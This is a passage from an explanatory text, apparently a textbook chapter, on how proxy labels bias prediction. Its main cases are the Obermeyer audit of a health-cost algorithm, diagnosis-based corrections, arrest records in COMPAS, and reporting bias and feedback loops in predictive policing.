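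The test with several permissible proxies can also pass a score that fails Coston's definition of discriminant validity. The definition requires the score to predict every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one, but the test uses only the impermissible proxy's average rank. If race ranked third out of four for everyone, always ahead of first-year grades, its average rank would be 3. That is above 2.5, so with enough people the score would pass, even though it predicted race better than it predicted first-year grades, the label it was trained on. Requiring the score to pass the single-proxy test against each permissible proxy would avoid this.

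If a score fails, Coston recommends collecting more cases first, in case the sample was too small. If the score still fails, the team should reconsider its choice of label and whether the task suits prediction at all. She warns against adjusting the model until it passes, because with enough attempts one version will pass by chance. A team that expects to try several versions should name them all before the first test, so that Holm's correction covers them.

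## Health care cost as a label for health need

Checking a label requires a second measure of the construct. Besides bills, hospitals have the same patients' diagnoses, blood test results and blood pressure readings. None of these is health need itself, but each could serve as a reference measure, meaning one closer to the construct than the label is. Obermeyer and colleagues used them to audit a commercial algorithm that many US health systems relied on.

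The algorithm helps to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other help with complex illness. Health systems and insurers apply similar tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. They use predicted need as a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is much harder to estimate.

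### The audit as a procedure

Outside auditors rarely see more than an algorithm's scores. Obermeyer's team also had the algorithm's inputs, its training label and a record of what happened to the patients. Another hospital with the same kinds of records could repeat the audit in five steps.

1. Choose the people whom the score affects. The sample was the primary care patients at a large academic hospital whom certain insurance contracts covered between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Each patient counted once for every year of data, which gave 11,929 and 88,080 patient-years.
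2. Find the scores at which something happens. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the primary care doctor received information about the patient and considered enrolment.
3. Link each score to later outcomes. The algorithm computed a score from one year's insurance claims. The team linked it to the next year's costs, and to the next year's health as recorded in the hospital's files. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions.
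4. Check calibration on the label. Among patients with the same score, do Black and white patients have the same average cost?
5. Repeat the check with the reference measure in place of the label.

The score affects who enters the programme, so the fifth step could give a misleading result if the programme had already improved those people's health. The team ran several extra analyses to rule out a large effect of this kind.

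| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the score that qualifies patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. An auditor who stopped after the fourth step would have missed this difference and judged the algorithm unbiased, because the two groups' costs differed by only 3 or 4%.

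The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs for Black patients were $1,801 lower per year. Part of that gap reflects which illnesses they had, but among patients with the same specific illnesses it was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

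Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, work and child care as possible barriers, along with distrust and discrimination. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The audit can't show how much each cause contributes.

Comparing average spending in the two groups would have been quicker but misleading. Black patients cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, but they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. The lower spending on Black patients appears only when equally sick patients are compared.

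The team ran a simulation to measure, in programme places, how far the scores were from treating equally ill people alike. Wherever a white patient just above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could use this as an admission rule, because it relies on illnesses recorded after the score and only moves Black patients in and white patients out.

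### The case for cost

The manufacturer had reasons for choosing cost. These programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most might be the ones who would benefit most from them. Insurers also record cost carefully for everyone they cover, whereas health has many dimensions and no single accepted measure. The choice was also common. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and hospitals, universities and government agencies have built similar models.

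The argument about savings is weaker than it looks, though. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, the programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that aimed only to save money would therefore look for patients with avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

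### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three models that differed only in their label. They left race out of the features, trained on two-thirds of the data, and looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores in the rest. The table gives the share of each outcome that these patients accounted for.

| Training label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
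|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounts for 12.1% of total costs instead of 16.5%, but its share of avoidable costs, which the programme might prevent, falls only from 18.7% to 18.2%. The model trained on avoidable cost does better than the total-cost model on every outcome except total cost. A health system that wants to prevent emergencies seems to have little reason to choose total cost over avoidable cost.

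The right share of Black patients depends on how need is distributed, so the share alone doesn't measure accuracy. It matters here because it rose together with the amount of illness in the top group. The 26.7% share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that the retrained model has to predict illness from the previous year's claims, which record less about people who get less care.

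### How much doctors corrected

Doctors could correct for the scores' mistakes, because they decided whether to enroll patients above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients, who made up 1.3% of the sample, with those who would have been selected under four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| Who gets the places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
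|---|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with similar scores and the worst predicted health | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even this may overstate the correction. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83), and the patients who enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random draw. Doctors were not responsible for all of this, because enrolment also depended on factors left out of the simulations, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

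The method in the third row is useful for a hospital that can't replace its vendor's score. The hospital keeps the cost-based score but, at each score level, chooses the patients with the worst predicted health. This method achieved most of the improvement that came from dropping the score.

### The repair with the manufacturer

The team had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

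Together they tried a new label, an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Since little else had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. It is weaker evidence that the new scores capture need, because the excess was measured by counting chronic conditions, and the new label was probably built partly on the same kind of count. Comparing the new scores with blood tests would have been a more independent check.

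### Diagnoses also depend on access

A chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so counting conditions may have the same problem as using cost. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than the audit found, so this objection barely weakens the audit's finding. It is more serious for the repair, because a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate the needs of people with undiagnosed illnesses.

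Obermeyer and colleagues also compared biomarkers, which don't depend on a doctor's choice of diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, these gaps correspond to differences in overall mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

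Biomarker data still depend partly on access to care, because a hospital has readings only for people who come in, and some blood tests need a doctor's order. If people in one group see a doctor only when they feel very ill, their readings will make the group look sicker than it is. A survey that tests everyone avoids this problem.

#### Blood tests in place of diagnoses

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey, asks people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also tests their blood. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used the survey's data on 18,000 adults to train a model that predicts a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race. They then compared the model's predictions with a fuller label, which counts people as diabetic if they have a doctor's diagnosis or their blood test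 indicates diabetes.

The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research suggesting that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%, so someone with a true risk of 2% could go untested if the model estimated it at 1%.

The fuller label is still incomplete, since one blood test can miss a case. But in a setting where access to a doctor doesn't determine who gets the test, it shows that a model can be calibrated for diagnoses and still mispredict diabetes.

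#### Correcting diagnoses without a better record

Most hospitals can't test everyone. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, instead use a measurement model for diagnosis. In their model, each person has an unrecorded severity and is diabetic if it is above zero. A doctor diagnoses them only if their severity also passes a second threshold, which is higher for people without health insurance.

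Suppose the threshold is 0.2 for insured people and 1 for uninsured people on the log-odds scale, ignoring the small individual differences that the model also allows. Among people with a 10% risk of diabetes, 8.3% of the insured and 3.9% of the uninsured would have a diagnosis. The records contain only these diagnosis rates, so the thresholds must come from another source. Mikhaeil and colleagues take them from public health research on how common diabetes is. Without such research, they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the predictions under a range of plausible thresholds.

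Disease stage can supply some of the missing information. When doctors test a group less often, they tend to diagnose its members later, when the illness is more advanced. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate how many people have an undiagnosed disease. The model then predicts each person's chance of a diagnosis if doctors tested them as often as the best-monitored group.

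In UK records on chronic kidney disease, people with diabetes were monitored most closely, and their odds of having a relevant urine test in a six-month period were about ten times higher. For people without diabetes, an ordinary model predicted too few cases. The number expected if they had been tested as often as people with diabetes was 1.55 times the model's prediction, and correcting for the difference in testing brought that ratio to 1.01. Nobody can observe diagnoses under a testing policy that never existed, so the 1.01 figure depends on the method's assumptions, including that tests are never wrong and that doctors test late-stage patients equally often in every group. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true number of cases, the correction reduced the ratio from 1.34 to 1.02. The method works only for diseases that get steadily worse and whose stage appears in the test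 results.

### A causal test for a biased label

Obermeyer's audit compares scores with chronic conditions, but its conclusion is about need. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when that step is justified. They start with a causal diagram in which need influences several records, such as cost and diagnoses. A record is unbiased in their sense if, among people with the same need, it doesn't depend on group. Writing R for the record, Y* for need and G for the group, the condition is

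R ⊥ G | Y*

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Cost fails this condition if equally ill patients cost different amounts depending on their race.

With one unbiased record as a reference measure, a team can test another label as follows.

1. Train a model on the label, with the group among its features, so that the scores are calibrated for the label in each group.
2. At each score, compare the average of the reference measure between groups.
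3. If the averages differ, conclude that need differs between people with the same score, and that the label is biased.

The reference measure depends only on need, so if two groups with the same score had the same distribution of need, they would also have the same distribution of the reference measure. If the measure's distribution differs between the groups, their distributions of need must differ too.

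Finding no difference is less informative. A clinic might record only whether a patient has any chronic illness. If, at a certain score, every patient in group A has one illness and every patient in group B has four, the records will look identical. To conclude that a score is fair, a team has to assume that the reference measure is detailed enough to reveal a difference in need. It also has to assume faithfulness, meaning that separate causal influences don't cancel out.

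The inference changes if the reference measure is a cause of need rather than an effect. For example, high blood pressure today may lead to greater need in five years. The inference then requires that people with the same blood pressure have the same later need, whatever their group. If so, equal blood pressure at a given score implies equal need, but a difference in blood pressure shows a difference in need only under the extra assumptions. A team therefore needs to know whether the measure is a cause or an effect of need before it interprets the result.

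#### What happens when the model knows a patient's race

Mhasawade and colleagues applied their ideas to the synthetic data from Obermeyer's study, treating cost as the biased label and chronic conditions as the unbiased reference. A model trained to predict cost without using race wasn't quite calibrated for cost. At the 55th percentile of scores, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions.

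A developer who trusted the cost label might try to fix the first problem by adding race to the features. Doing this made costs at the 55th percentile equal, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions. As in the invented spending example, the model without race had overestimated costs for the group with less access to care, which partly made up for that group's lower spending.

With a good label, adding race can instead make predictions more accurate. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the fuller diabetes label without race, it underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. For instance, Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had an actual rate close to 2%. Including race corrected the underestimates. So even a team concerned only with accuracy can't decide whether to use race until it has examined the label.

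The causal test's weak point is its first requirement, an unbiased measure. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that chronic conditions are such a measure, although diagnosis depends on access to care. The assumption is fairly safe for this dataset, because missed diagnoses among Black patients would make the measured gap too small. In other datasets, the error could exaggerate the gap. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to identify a biased label when no unbiased measure is available, or when nobody knows enough to draw the causal diagram.

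### A check on a small sample

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a check called AEquity that a team could run before collecting much data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then approximately reconstructs it. AEquity uses the change in reconstruction error as the sample grows to estimate how many examples a model would need to learn about a group, and reports the base-2 logarithm of that number. If two groups with the same label have very different values, the label may be picking out different kinds of people in each group.

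Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients from the health cost data, half of them Black and half white. When they defined high risk by total cost, the values for the two groups of high-risk patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Since 2 to the power of 0.47 is about 1.4, one group would need roughly 40% more examples than the other. When they defined high risk by chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under all three labels, but least under chronic conditions.

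The check, which used about 3% of the data, therefore pointed to the label that Obermeyer's audit supports. However, the answer was already known in this case, and the check measures similarity, not need. Two groups may differ because they have different illnesses, even if the label is right for both.

In another of the study's examples, predicting deaths, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller difference between Black and white people for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00), and they chose the five-year label. That label would be a poor choice for a hospital that needs to know who is likely to die this year. AEquity could help a team decide which labels to examine first, but the team should use it only on labels that already fit the goal.

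### Pain in place of an x-ray grade

A better label can change what doctors believe about the cause of a problem, as well as who would get help, as in the examples so far. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan pairs the cost audit with a study of knee osteoarthritis that he conducted with other researchers. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade the damage on their x-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the standard grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some of the damage.

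A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grade would miss whatever they miss. The researchers instead trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the x-ray alone. They trained it on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, and among patients with the same model score, it was 6.1. The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the model score for 43%, which suggests that much of the unexplained pain came from inside the knee.

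The model predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, which suggests that it was not just recognising race from the x-ray and using it to guess pain. The training sample mattered as well as the label. A model trained without any Black patients explained only about half as much of the gap as models trained on equally large, diverse samples.

The model accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't say which features of the knee it was using. They estimated that replacing the grade with the model's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The study didn't test whether those patients would do better after surgery.

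### What vendors and regulators have done

When the audit appeared in October 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to build a better predictor of health. They hoped to include it in a later version of the product and to see other companies follow. The 84% reduction came from an experiment, not from a score in use.

Regulators have concentrated on discrimination and data quality more than on labels. According to Gulamali and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency emphasises that data should represent the patients on whom a model will be used. Following that guidance wouldn't have prevented this problem, because even perfectly representative billing data record less spending on Black patients. A final rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under Section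 1557 of the Affordable Care Act comes closer to addressing it. The rule bars health care organisations from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients' care, so it concerns the decisions that follow from a score. A hospital still has to work out for itself whether a cost-based label is causing a disparity.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test for bias and sets standards for how they manage data. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

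## Arrest as a label for crime

Courts have no equivalent of the blood test a hospital can use when it doubts its records, so they can't test whether a defendant has committed another crime. Most crimes leave no record that names the offender unless the police make an arrest, and an arrest depends on victims, witnesses and officers as well as on the offender. A team that wants to check an arrest label has to combine several incomplete sources, then work out how much its conclusions depend on what all of them leave out.

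Two kinds of tool learn from crime records. Person-level scores estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again within a set period, and judges and parole boards consult them when deciding whom to release. Place-based systems forecast where in a city crime will happen, and police departments use them to plan patrols. Both depend on the police learning about crimes, but patrols planned from the forecasts can also change which crimes the police learn about next.

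### COMPAS and re-arrest

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

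Critics, including the company that makes COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated for re-arrest. Several mathematicians and computer scientists then proved that, if two groups have different re-arrest rates, an imperfect score can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates. A larger share of the group with the higher rate gets high scores, even among people who are not re-arrested.

Both sides of this dispute treated a new arrest as a new crime. But a score can be calibrated for re-arrest and miscalibrated for crime, just as the hospital algorithm was calibrated for cost and miscalibrated for illness. Coston's test, which COMPAS narrowly failed for race, also relies on re-arrest being a reasonable stand-in for crime.

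### Other records of crime

Three other sources each fill in part of what arrest records leave out.

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Victimisation surveys | Crimes that victims never reported | Murders and crimes with no individual victim, such as drug sales; the offender's name |
| Self-reports by offenders | Crimes that nobody else noticed | Whatever people conceal; most adults, since the main studies follow young people in a few places |
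| Police incident records | Reported crimes that led to no arrest | Unreported crimes; often any way to link two crimes by one person |

Victimisation surveys show that many crimes are never reported to the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 2018 US report in which 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported to the police. Reporting also varies with the race of the victim and offender. In a study that the paper describes, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, against 25–33% for other combinations of Black and white victims and offenders. This difference is hard to guess, since many Black Americans distrust the police and might be expected to report fewer crimes.

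Self-reports provide the strongest evidence against drug arrests as a label. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. A score trained on re-arrest for any offence will reflect this difference.

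### The case for violent arrests

Many researchers who evaluate risk scores therefore look only at arrests for violent crime. The criminologists Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, among others, have defended this label as less distorted than the alternatives. Supporters give three reasons. First, the racial proportions of violent offenders, as described by victims in victimisation surveys, roughly match those in arrest records. Second, several studies have found that among violent crimes the police know about, Black offenders are less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Third, officers have less freedom to ignore a stabbing than cannabis possession.

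These arguments concern averages, which can hide differences between crimes and places. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, looked for such differences in police incident records from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often each kind of crime led to an arrest. The last column is the average within-state gap in arrest rates between white and Black offenders.

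| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Overall, white offenders had the higher arrest rate for all five offences, though the gap was small for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, these figures suggest that arrest data understate Black people's share of offending, whereas the common worry is that they exaggerate it.

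Geography explains much of the racial difference in statewide arrest rates. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

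Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find a suspect. Police forces may also differ in how they record crimes. If some leave out incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high. The records don't show which explanation is right.

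The researchers then used regression to compare similar crimes, accounting for factors such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery, but only 3–4% higher odds for assault, and there was no significant difference for murder or rape. The association between being white and being arrested also varied with the victim's race. It was usually positive when the victim was white, but weaker or negative when the victim was Black. A single correction for race would therefore be wrong for many cases.

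The records include only crimes known to the police, who sometimes arrest the wrong person, and they mostly count Hispanic people as white. Because of these limits, the study doesn't show that arrests understate violence by Black people in general, but it makes it hard to treat violent arrests as an equally good record of everyone's behaviour.

#### How differences in arrest rates affect a score

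The chance of arrest varies much more between offences than between races. If we multiply the survey's reporting rates by the average arrest rates in the 16 states, roughly 7% of rapes lead to an arrest (0.25 × 0.29), compared with 38% of aggravated assaults (0.61 × 0.63). These figures are rough because the two sources cover different places and years, but they suggest that a score trained on arrests for any violent crime will greatly understate the danger from someone likely to commit rape. Fogliato and colleagues recommend correcting for this or building separate tools for particular crimes.

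Location matters less for people who offend often. If each assault independently carries its city's chance of arrest, someone who commits one assault is about half as likely to be arrested for it in Memphis as in Nashville. After five assaults, the chance of at least one arrest is 78% in Memphis and 98% in Nashville. Re-arrest is therefore a better record of frequent offending than of whether someone offends at all. However, the chances may not be independent, since some people are good at avoiding the police.

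Past arrests, which most risk scores use as a feature, have the same defects as the label. A defendant from Nashville tends to have a longer record than one from Memphis who has done the same things. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed in their simulation of policing that adding the defendant's neighbourhood can worsen the problem.

### Sensitivity analysis

When no data can fill a gap, a team can still find out how much the gap matters. Suppose 30% of defendants in group A and 20% of those in group B have a new arrest within two years. If we assume that the police arrest no innocent people, then

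share who reoffend = share re-arrested ÷ share of reoffenders whom the police catch

The table shows what three assumptions about the police imply.

| Reoffenders caught in A | Reoffenders caught in B | Reoffending in A | Reoffending in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% | 75% | 40% |

The same arrest records are compatible with no difference in offending, a moderate difference or a large one.

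In their 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues extend this idea to the measures in the COMPAS dispute. They call people who reoffended without being arrested hidden recidivists, and use α for their share of a group. For simplicity, they assume that only one of the two groups has hidden recidivists.

Suppose group A's record is complete and shows that 30% reoffended. Group B has 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a new arrest and another 100 reoffended without one, so α is 0.10 and B's true rate is also 30%. The score rated 300 people in B as high risk, and 120 of them had a new arrest. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rated high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it rated low risk. Both rates in B depend on how many of the 100 people who reoffended without a new arrest the score rated high risk.

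| Assumption about group B | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| There are no hidden recidivists | 22.5% | 40% |
| All 100 were rated high risk | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| 60 were rated high risk, the same share as among people with a new arrest | 17.1% | 40% |
| All 100 were rated low risk | 25.7% | 60% |

For example, if all 100 were rated high risk, the 180 apparent false positives fall to 80, out of 700 people who truly did not reoffend. Without further assumptions, the true rates could be anywhere between the extremes in the second and fourth rows.

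#### COMPAS under different assumptions

In the Broward County data, white and Black defendants would have the same reoffending rate if 12% of the white defendants were hidden recidivists and none of the Black defendants were. Fogliato and colleagues found that, for most ways of distributing these hidden recidivists, the gap in error rates would be wider than the one ProPublica reported. Equal reoffending rates would therefore not necessarily remove the gap, which some people had attributed entirely to different re-arrest rates. The third row of the invented example shows why. If the hidden recidivists resemble the known ones, many of them have high scores. Reclassifying them as correct predictions lowers the false positive rate for white defendants, which was already the lower of the two.

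Hidden recidivism could also undermine the claim that COMPAS is calibrated. With α at 0.04, the score could fail a standard calibration test, depending on how the hidden recidivists were distributed. At 0.07, it could fail however they were distributed. In another version of the test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough for COMPAS to fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. With a limit on how many could share a score, it took 30.

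These numbers are small partly because the tests check for statistical significance, not whether a difference is large enough to matter to a judge. The 20 people also have to be in the worst possible place. A team should therefore report a plausible case alongside the extremes, and the size of the calibration gap as well as the p-value.

Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from their second dataset, Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and no Black reoffenders had, the score could already be calibrated for crime. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores in response would then create a bias and widen the difference in how courts treated the two groups.

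The assumption that hidden offending is concentrated among white people fits the evidence on drugs, but not the later figures for robbery and assault, where Black offenders were more likely to escape arrest. Both datasets in the 2020 paper mix many kinds of offence, so a team using such data should repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption. It can take plausible ranges from victimisation surveys and incident records, separately for each type of offence, and report the point at which its conclusion would change. If that point is well inside the plausible range, the conclusion isn't safe to act on.

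### Forecasting crime from victims' reports

Place-based systems can avoid arrests altogether by using crimes that victims report. PredPol, for many years one of the largest US vendors, said that it didn't use arrests or drug offences. Its published model resembles one for earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in area n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the area's background rate, and the sum covers the times tᵢ of earlier recorded crimes in the area. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. The forecast for an area therefore depends on how often someone records a crime there.

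Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when victims in some areas report crimes less often. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across 19 districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the past half-year, and 13% to 33% of victims had gone to the police. The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match these rates, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 squares, each one kilometre across, as hot spots for patrols.

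In Usaquén, which had the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate, the model predicted only about a fifth as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 26% too many hot spots. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it. A model trained on all the simulated crimes, including unreported ones, did not have these disparities. A simple moving average trained on the reported crimes did about as badly as the more complex model, which suggests that the label caused the errors.

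Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, the obvious correction, gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places. If only 13% of victims go to the police, a square with ten crimes has a 25% chance of producing no reports (0.87 to the power of 10), and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

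The model being tested had the same form as the one that generated the simulated crimes, so real forecasts would probably be less accurate. However, Akpinar and colleagues also reduced the city's population to a fortieth of its size to save computing time. This left fewer crimes in each square and may have exaggerated the random errors that made the repair fail.

A city without a survey could still look for unusual reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reports with those from areas with similar crime records. This comparison can suggest where to investigate, but according to the paper, an unusual pattern isn't an estimate of missing crime. If reporting is equally poor in all the similar areas, none of them will stand out.

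### Feedback

Patrolling officers also find crimes for themselves. If those discoveries go into the training data, the model's forecasts help to create its future labels.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the danger of using police records to predict drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived, and ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records. In their simulation, officers recorded more drug crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those records went back into the algorithm. It kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

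#### Why a small difference can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this result with coloured balls in an urn. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, East and West, and one police officer. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for East and black for West. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

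Suppose an officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to East and 10% of visits to West. If the urn starts out evenly mixed, West will at first supply 10/21, or 47.6%, of the new balls. This is the correct share, and it should stay there. But as the urn approaches that mix, the officer makes only 47.6% of visits to West, so West's share of new balls falls to about 45%. That reduces visits to West further, and the cycle repeats. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer will spend all their time in East.

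If the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles at a random mix that depends on its starting contents. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, so the officer never learns that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the officer is. Let w be the weight on crimes that officers discover and 1 − w the weight on crimes that residents report. The table shows West's long-run share of patrols, calculated with Ensign and colleagues' formula, when the crime rate is 20% in East and 10% in West. At those rates, West should get a third of the patrols.

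| Weight on discovered crimes | West's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 10% | 32.5% |
| 0% | 33.3% |

Reports can't remove the error completely, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but it becomes very small when discoveries have little weight. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. A system that uses all recorded crime might therefore have only a weak feedback loop, while one that concentrates on drug offences, which officers mostly discover themselves, could have a strong one. The calculation also assumes that residents report crime equally in both neighbourhoods, which the Bogotá survey contradicts.

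#### Correcting the loop

If the officer has a 90% chance of going to East each day and a 10% chance of going to West, East will produce nine times as many discoveries as West even when the two have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding most of the discoveries from the neighbourhood that police visit more. The system keeps each discovery from East with a probability of 10% and each discovery from West with a probability of 90%. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, the number of discoveries kept from each neighbourhood is now proportional to its crime. Survey statisticians do much the same without discarding any data, by giving each observation a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.

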